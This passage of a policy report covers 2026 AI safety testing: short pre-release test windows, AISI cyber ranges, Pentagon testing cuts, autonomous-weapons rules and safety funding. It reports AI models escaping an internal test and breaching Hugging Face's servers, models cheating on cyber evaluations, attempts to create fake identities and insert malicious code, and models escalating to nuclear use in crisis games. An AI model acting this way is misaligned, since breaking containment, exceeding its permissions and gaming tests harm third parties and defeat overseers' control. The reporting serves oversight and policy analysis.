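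| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | AISI | 4 days |

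Of these models, only GPT-4o got the 20 working days in the European code. But METR had longer with GPT-5 than with either of the two earlier models in the table, so testing time has not fallen steadily since the Financial Times report. Many developers publish no figures, so these cases may not be typical.

Testers who have little time may also reach no conclusion. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

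Developers could allow more time for outside testing without releasing models less often. Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview between 29 September 2025 and 7 April 2026, an average of nine weeks apart. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that it would soon release GPT-6 Astra, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Four weeks of outside testing would fit within either company's cycle, but the company would have to wait longer to earn money from each finished model.

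Testers who work with several developers have less spare time. If four companies each released a model every nine weeks and an institute spent four weeks testing each model, it would have to do 16 weeks of testing every nine weeks. It would need two teams, which would have very little time left to develop new tests.

### What a short test misses

A simple calculation illustrates why a few extra weeks can matter. Suppose that at any moment testers are finding flaws at a rate of a quarter of the remaining flaws per week. After *t* weeks, they have missed:

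share missed = e^(−0.25t)

After one week, they have missed 78% of the flaws. The figure is slightly above 75% because the number left to find falls during the week, and the rate of discovery falls with it. The formula gives these results for some of the testing times above:

| Testing time | Share of flaws missed |
|---|---|
| 3 working days | 86% |
| 1 week | 78% |
| 3 weeks | 47% |
| 4 weeks (20 working days) | 37% |
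| 8 weeks | 14% |
| 6 months | 0.2% |

Testers can keep looking for faults after a model is released. If they tested for one week before the release and continued until the next model arrived eight weeks after it, they would miss only 11% of the faults. But the public would have been using the faulty model for those eight weeks.

The weekly rate of 0.25 is invented, and some real flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half are easy, with a weekly rate of 0.5, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.05. Testers would still miss 78% in the first week, but after eight weeks they would miss 34% instead of 14%, and nearly all of those would be hard ones. Early results could therefore make testers too confident about what a few more weeks would achieve.

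The formula also gives a spelling mistake the same weight as a recipe for a weapon, and it counts a flaw as dealt with once someone finds it. It leaves out flaws the developer found before outside testing began and any the developer introduced by changing the model afterward. It also assumes that the tests can reveal every flaw, which becomes less likely as models become too capable for them.

### Cyber tests that lasted only months

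AISI's cyber tests in 2026 are a well-documented case of models outgrowing tests. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One, called The Last Ones, represents a small company's weakly defended network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI warned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models. By May, a newer version of Mythos had doubled the Preview's success rate and solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

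AISI responded with harder ranges. It spent five months designing, building and securing the hardest, Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it the first time AISI tested them. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

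| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (May version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (May version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

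OpenAI's models went from never solving the Zero Energy range to always solving it, with no intermediate success rate to serve as a warning. AISI can still compare models by the time and cost of their solutions. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But the range can no longer show whether a model could break into a better-protected network.

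AISI cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what the public versions would do. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI still says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

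Lasting tests are getting harder to build. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a human, was doubling every eight months. In February it estimated 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than that. Even at the February rate, task length would slightly more than double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. Developers can't avoid the problem just by not teaching their models to hack, because these abilities increasingly come with general progress in programming and independent work, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains.

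Tests with several levels of difficulty stay useful longer, because the upper levels can still separate models after the lower ones have become too easy. The security company Irregular, for example, tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenge.

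A high score can also be misleading. In July AISI found that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut to the answer may lack the skill the test was meant to measure, so someone has to check how it got the answer.

### The Hugging Face incident

Tests of dangerous abilities can cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI models got out of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. The models were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

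The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

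Hugging Face's security team first tried using another model, from a leading American developer, to help with the defence, but the model's restrictions on cyber work hindered the team. Fortune (2026) reports that the team used an open model from China's Z.ai instead.

OpenAI was slow to act on the danger. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. In early July the company's security staff dealt with an outage that the models had caused, then let the tests resume. The leaders who oversaw that response did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen. The models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, nearly eight weeks after the first warning.

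Much of that delay was avoidable. OpenAI already had software that monitored some of its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not use the software on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That alert would have been of little use unless it reached someone who understood it and could stop the test.

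OpenAI's response slowed its research as well as its testing. The company isolated the research model, moved staff to security and alignment, and paused reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during training or testing. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the activity.

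Anthropic and Meta reported similar problems, with models escaping from internal tests. AISI also recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its own cyber testing, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The models tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests.

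Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. Improving containment therefore took some of the time available for testing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier models are generally becoming harder to monitor, so monitoring may not stay as effective as OpenAI found it in this case.

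The incident also drew attention in Washington. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that officials and companies were preparing safety measures they had not made public. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a pending AI bill to cover containment.

### Delays, limited releases and automated tests

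Companies have sometimes slowed down when their tests found a danger. In August 2026 OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Sam Altman said the company had always promised to act if abilities outran "the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

OpenAI used the time to test its safeguards more thoroughly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly, but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI took these steps to reduce the danger before the public got the model, and neither a commercial deadline nor close competition with Anthropic prevented the delay.

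Even Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the race between developers, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). But he feared that pressure to race would lead companies to "skip steps in the oversight process". His account deserves some weight because he gave up shares to leave, though he had worked there for only four months.

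Limiting access gives defenders time to fix flaws, but only until attackers get similar tools. AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. That comparison doesn't show how soon open models will match the much larger advances of 2026.

Automation could help testers find more flaws each week. In the missed-flaw calculation, the share they miss depends on the rate of discovery multiplied by the testing time. If software let them find flaws eight times as fast, they would miss 14% after one week, the same share as after eight weeks at the current rate.

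AISI has released several tools that help with testing. One stops a test early when the results are precise enough, so that testers can use the computing power where they are still uncertain. Another helps staff follow what an agent did over a long task. The institute also publishes much of its testing software and says other organisations can use it to build their own testing platforms. In July its engineers described using frontier models to look for security mistakes in the institute's research platform.

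These tools should help most with tests that people already know how to run. The five months AISI spent on Zero Energy suggest that designing a hard new test remains slow. Investigating strange results can take even longer. AISI was still publishing findings in October about why Mythos 5 had misbehaved in its tests. The best reason for optimism is that the models that make old tests obsolete can also help write and check new ones. But nobody has published figures showing that this help is growing as fast as the abilities testers must measure.

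### Models that companies keep to themselves

A model can do useful work or cause harm without being released. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" in a risk report. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, agent work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many experimental versions it trains and evaluates in its ordinary research.

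By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether.

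OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back again even at a cost. It also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees share these fears or check the tests that caused them. But people have voiced some of these concerns under their own names. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The Hugging Face incident showed that an internal model could harm another company before anyone considered releasing it.

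Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but developers now schedule outside tests around a model's public launch, and an internal model wouldn't have one. AISI and other reviewers would need access during training, or before staff started using the model for their work.

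## Whether military testing keeps pace with adoption

AI companies' safety tests look mainly for dangers to the public. The armed forces also have to test whether a system works for the people who will rely on it in war, when connections are poor, time is short and an enemy is trying to fool the system. That testing is falling behind adoption. The Pentagon's 2024 manual for operational testing of AI leaves out generative models, which more than two million Pentagon staff now use. In 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing by more than half.

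### How the Pentagon tests a system

A new weapon normally goes through several rounds of tests. The contractor tests parts and prototypes. The programme office buying the weapon then runs developmental tests to check whether the design meets its technical requirements. Finally, a test agency outside the programme office has ordinary troops use the weapon on realistic missions. Live-fire tests measure how much damage a weapon does, or how much a vehicle and its crew can survive.

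The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire tests of the most important programmes. It approves test plans, judges the results, and reports to Congress and the defence secretary. The law requires operational testing before mass production. Congress created the office in 1983 after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

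The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds testing steps for AI. For software that recognises vehicles in drone video, testers would first examine the model by itself, then install it on the drone, where a compressed version may perform worse, and finally watch crews use it. They must also keep a set of test data that the developer never sees, with unfamiliar examples and faulty inputs, because a model could otherwise pass by having learned the test.

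The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because testers understand it best. It excludes generative AI until suitable procedures mature. The manual therefore covers the drone software but not the chatbots on GenAI.mil, or Agent Network's targeting agents if they run on language models. For developmental tests, the Pentagon has published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The Pentagon's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* refers readers to such guidance because no approved policy is available yet.

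### Why language models are hard to test

A tester who has fired a missile at two ranges can usually estimate how it will perform at distances in between. This is harder with machine learning, because a small change in the input can produce a very different output. The Department of Defense acknowledges that testers have no theory for estimating how a system will perform between the cases they have tried.

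A language model also has no fixed list of tasks. An officer may use the same model to summarise a report and to compare plans for an attack. Its skill at summarising is weak evidence that it can compare plans well, so testers have to test each important use separately.

Rare failures take the most work to rule out. Suppose testers want to be 95% confident that a model fails less often than some rate *p*. If they see no failures at all, the number of independent trials they need is:

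n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

At 100 trials a day, ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 on a single task would take all 30 days that Hegseth allows between a model's public release and its military use. A computer can run and mark thousands of simple office questions in an hour, so 30 days may be plenty for testing a chatbot that drafts letters. Exercises with real staff officers are much slower, and someone has to judge whether each resulting plan was good.

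A new version then puts the old results in doubt. Testers can easily repeat the same questions on the new model, but they cannot assume that officers will work with it as they did with the old one. If an exercise takes three months to plan, run and analyse, and the supplier releases a model every two months, the results will always be for a model that the Pentagon is supposed to have replaced.

Security approval already takes far longer than 30 days, and it does not establish that a system is useful in combat. Courtney found that neither the testing manual nor Hegseth's memo includes deliberate attacks on a model as a formal stage of testing. A system could therefore pass its operational tests and still be easy for an enemy to deceive. The services also do not have to accept one another's results. If the Air Force approved a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy could require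 it to go through approval again from the start before using it on ships' turbines.

Courtney proposes dividing AI into three levels of risk. Office tools would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools that support missions, such as aids for intelligence analysts, would get a 15-day review if another service had already approved them. Weapons and targeting systems would go through full testing. This would focus testers' time where mistakes do the most harm. But a general-purpose model can move from the lowest level to the highest when a user types a different question, so the Pentagon would have to classify uses rather than models and stop people from using an office tool to pick targets.

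Some of the missing methods could come from NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum. It required officials to submit standard tests by 3 October, but it isn't publicly clear whether they did. The White House asked officials to send the methods to two presidential advisers for review before publication "where appropriate", so they could have met the deadline without publishing anything.

### The cuts to the testing office

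On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the office's plans to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile shield had partly triggered the decision.

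The office had 126 authorized civilian posts before the order, of which 106 were filled. The fullest breakdown is in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress:

| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
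| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May figures add up to 89 rather than 126, perhaps because the table leaves out units the office later closed. One of those units dealt with emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office has since rebuilt its cyber and space staff faster than the rest.

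It also oversees fewer programmes, 173 in fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before. Some left the list because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole fall. Even so, programmes per authorized civilian post rose from 2.1 to 3.8, counting the posts restored by January.

Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. They described gaps in electronic warfare, including the jamming that drones have to survive. Hegseth had also ended the office's contractor support, which cut off access to test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts limit how deeply the office can examine weapons, but it did not identify any faulty weapon that reached troops because of them.

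The office's own figures neither prove nor rule out harm. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged 16 of 26 test programmes adequate, a share similar to earlier years. The weapons themselves did worse than usual on two of three measures:

| Systems judged to be | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in their missions | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable (reliable, safe and usable) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
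| Able to survive attack | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

These samples are small. Even if nothing had changed since 2016–2024, four or fewer of 11 systems would turn out effective about 20% of the time, and three or fewer of 13 would turn out suitable about 6% of the time. Most of the systems are ordinary weapons rather than AI. Fiscal 2025 also ended only four months after the cuts, so any damage to testing would show up mainly in later reports.

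Outsiders may find those reports harder to get. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this would strengthen "operational security", according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group that has republished the files. The reports were unclassified, and federal law requires an unclassified version. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross had asked Hegseth to explain. Outside engineers and journalists have used these reports to notice faults that officials would rather not discuss, though soldiers' safety does not depend directly on the reports being online.

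### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has a separate set of checks for weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

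Most such weapons need approval from senior officials at two points:

| When | Who reviews the weapon | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A design that permits human judgement and stays within limits of time and place, a legal review, and a plan for testing |
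| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Realistic tests, safeguards against failure and enemy interference, and trained operators with clear controls |

Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised defences that protect bases or ships from sudden missile attacks. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal one. Engineers have to retest a weapon already in service if they change its software, or if it changes its own behaviour through machine learning. This rule is sound for AI but becomes expensive when drone makers release new software every few weeks.

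The senior review also leaves out much military AI. A program that recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, because the officer decides, so the directive does not require senior review for it. But an officer who approves 50 recommendations an hour may have little more influence than the operator of an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

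Trump ordered an update to the 2023 text by 3 September 2026, with a further review of the text every year. Lawyers at Crowell thought this could lead to a major change in policy. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, and no announcement seems to have attracted press coverage. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules. A new version could close the gap for targeting software, or it could make the reviews easier to skip. Trump's order is compatible with either outcome, because it called for both "deliberate adoption" and respect for the chain of command.

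### How haste could lead to mistaken attacks

In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had misidentified the aircraft as enemy missiles, and the crews had seconds to decide whether to trust the identification. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a machine's advice. Having a person approve each attack offers little protection if that person lacks the time, information or training to disagree.

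Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who wrote about Trump's memorandum, and Lauren Kahn studied this in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the experiment cannot show how often trained officers trust AI too much in combat. But it suggests that giving millions of staff a short introduction to AI could increase over-trust before reducing it.

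Speed makes the problem worse even if the software is no less accurate. The number of mistaken attacks is:

targets proposed × share that are wrong × share of errors the reviewers miss

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that software proposes 1,000 targets, 2% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Four mistaken attacks get through. If the same staff have to review 3,000 targets and catch only 40% of the errors, 36 get through, nine times as many. Halving the software's error rate would still leave 18. A test of the software alone can therefore miss most of the danger, so testers also need to observe the reviewers working at the speed a war would require.

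AI can also reduce mistakes. It may detect a school in a recent satellite image that a tired analyst overlooks, or find conflicting records about a building in two databases. A fair comparison would test officers with and without the software on the same cases, with the same deadline.

### Language models in simulated crises

Haste could also turn a crisis into a war. If both sides use AI to plan faster, each has less time to learn whether an alarming move was a mistake, and a model that tends to recommend force could make a hurried leader more likely to use it.

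In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and more than 300 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose both a public signal and an action. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

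At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. The deadline result matters most here because military planners would use AI when time is short.

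An earlier experiment found similar behaviour. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of a single model run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, and tested five models this way in three starting situations. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

These experiments do not show how likely AI is to start a nuclear war. The models played text games without real deaths, and they may have treated nuclear weapons as another move in a story. The researchers also chose the rules and the available actions, which can make escalation more or less attractive. Payne's 21 games used only three models, all of which have newer successors. No government says it lets a chatbot decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a person may refuse an AI adviser's recommendation to attack.

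It is also hard to say whether the models were unusually aggressive without human players in the same game. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed from them on particular actions and on how much violence to use. Telling a model to act as a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made little difference to its choices, although real people with such different characters would presumably disagree.

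A test of a planning assistant should include crises with deadlines, human players for comparison, and options to wait or back down. An assistant that writes excellent orders in peacetime could still give bad advice in a crisis, and the Pentagon would not discover this by counting users or hours saved.

### AI in the war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran is the best-known case of a frontier model in combat, but it has yielded little public evidence about safety. Press reports about Claude and the Maven Smart System make it reasonable to conclude that AI helped with targeting, but they do not show how much difference it made. "Identifying targets" could mean that a model searched thousands of documents for possible sites, ranked sites that analysts had already found, or proposed an attack that an officer then approved. An error would have different causes and remedies in each case.

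The reports also do not show whether AI played any part in the airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren. To find out, investigators would need a record of who or what first proposed the target, how old the information was, what the software recommended, and how long a person spent checking it. That record could also show that the software was not at fault, if the mistake came from an old map or a human decision.

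The war's outcome is no substitute for that evidence, because a military can use AI to hit thousands of real targets and still make more mistakes than it would have in a slower campaign. Only the military can compare the error rates, and it would have to count errors that enemy governments, aid workers and journalists report as well as those its own staff notice.

### When fighting is the test

Supporters of faster adoption reply that no test range can reproduce a war, where troops discover problems that testers never imagined and the enemy changes tactics as soon as a new weapon appears. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops get useful equipment sooner.

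Delays in getting equipment to troops can kill them. In February 2005, Marines in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles that could withstand mines and roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not start buying such vehicles in bulk until 2007, while roadside bombs remained the main killer of American troops. A rule that forbade any use before perfect test results would have made that delay longer, though testing did not cause most of it.

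DOT&E accepts part of this argument. It now plans to use data from early versions of a system that are already in service, and wants to combine contractor, developmental and operational tests where it can. Earlier tests can also save time. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the start of a programme, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August it had not carried out any of them, according to Senator Warren's office.

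Field use tests a system only if someone records what happens. In ten of its 28 system evaluations for fiscal 2025, DOT&E could not fully judge performance because early use and early tests had produced too little data. The Pentagon's faster buying route widens this gap. About 110 programmes were using that route in February 2026, and DOT&E oversaw 15 of them. Its staff worry that the services could choose the route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

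Field use works best as a test when failures happen often, are easy to see and do little damage. The argument for learning in the field is strong for drones, because a drone that loses its signal falls to the ground and its maker can send new software the next week. A targeting program that overlooks civilians may leave no obvious sign for the officer who used it, so the Pentagon would need good records and a way to investigate mistakes before it could learn from field use. A trial in which the software makes recommendations that nobody acts on would provide much of the same information at no risk to civilians.

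### What Congress has proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027 that would turn some of these practices into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft supports autonomous weapons but would make the reviews in Directive 3000.09 a legal requirement, so that a defence secretary could no longer change them alone. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets.

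The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would greatly help the military use field experience as test evidence. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The draft would also require DOT&E to check that autonomous systems work against enemies who adapt, in a year when the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

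None of this binds the Pentagon unless it is in the final act. The two chambers usually settle their differences late in the year, and Trump signed the previous act on 18 December. That act already required enough money for DOT&E to do its job, but this had little effect, and a new duty could have just as little if the office lacks staff. The same act ordered a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, but Courtney expects it only by June 2027, long after many of Hegseth's projects will have put systems into use.

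A separate bill would make the suppliers report more. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed it in October (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to disclose who can access their models' weights (the values that make up a trained model), past cases in which a model got around its safeguards, and actions a model took without being told to. They would also have to confirm every 90 days that this information was still accurate.

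A supplier would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report dangerous behaviour by a model. The seven days would start only when the supplier discovered that the problem was material. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the early warnings, so the seven days might not have begun until after the break-in.

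## Money for safety, and proposals to slow down

A supplier that reports a dangerous fault within seven days still has to fix it, which takes researchers who know how and enough time before the next model arrives. Developers spend far more on making AI capable than anyone spends on making it safe. In autumn 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on the pace of AI so that safety work could keep up.

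### How much money goes to safety

Frontier developers do not usually publish a yearly total for safety spending. Public and charitable money is easier to count, though the best-documented figures are a few years old:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, a US foundation now called Coefficient Giving | About $46 million in 2023 | Grants for AI safety |
| British government | £100 million from 2023 | Setting up what became AISI |
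| ARIA, a British research agency | £59 million over several years | Mathematical guarantees for AI systems |
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million from 2023, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy | University research on safe machine learning |
| US Congress | $10 million for fiscal 2024 | Setting up what became CAISI |

If the funders had paid all of this in a single year, the total would have been about $280 million, or 7% of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic alone spent on computing power for research in 2025. Some budgets have grown since. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for health and "AI resilience". If 1% of that went to safety research, it would provide $250 million, nearly as much as the table's total.

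Companies probably spend more on safety than charities do. Each 1% of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 cost about $41 million, almost as much as Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but that phrase could mean 5% or 30%. Anthropic has begun to report how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

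Companies don't always give safety work the resources they promise. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

### What counts as safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that roughly 30,000 AI papers published from 2017 to 2022, about 2% of the total, dealt with safety. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working to prevent an AI catastrophe, with a range of 200 to 1,000. In 2025 the researcher Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100, of whom 600 did technical work. If 100,000 people do AI research worldwide, which is only a rough guess, those 600 are 0.6% of them.

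Much of the gap between 2% and 0.6% comes from different definitions of safety. The Georgetown count could include a paper on how to stop a sticker on a road sign from fooling a car's camera, but someone counting only work to keep people in control of very capable AI would leave it out. Companies also have to decide whether to count cybersecurity, content filters and work that makes a chatbot more accurate, so the same company could honestly report spending 2% or 20% of its budget on safety.

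Safety spending is far below capability spending by any sensible definition. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Science* that companies and governments should put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. It is hard to say whether a third is right, because nobody knows how much faster safety research would go with more money. Some safety research lacks experienced people or access to frontier models, which a foundation's grant cannot always buy.

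### What DARPA pays for

Defence money pays for safety research too, mostly of the kind that a narrow definition leaves out:

| DARPA programme | Began | Aim |
|---|---|---|
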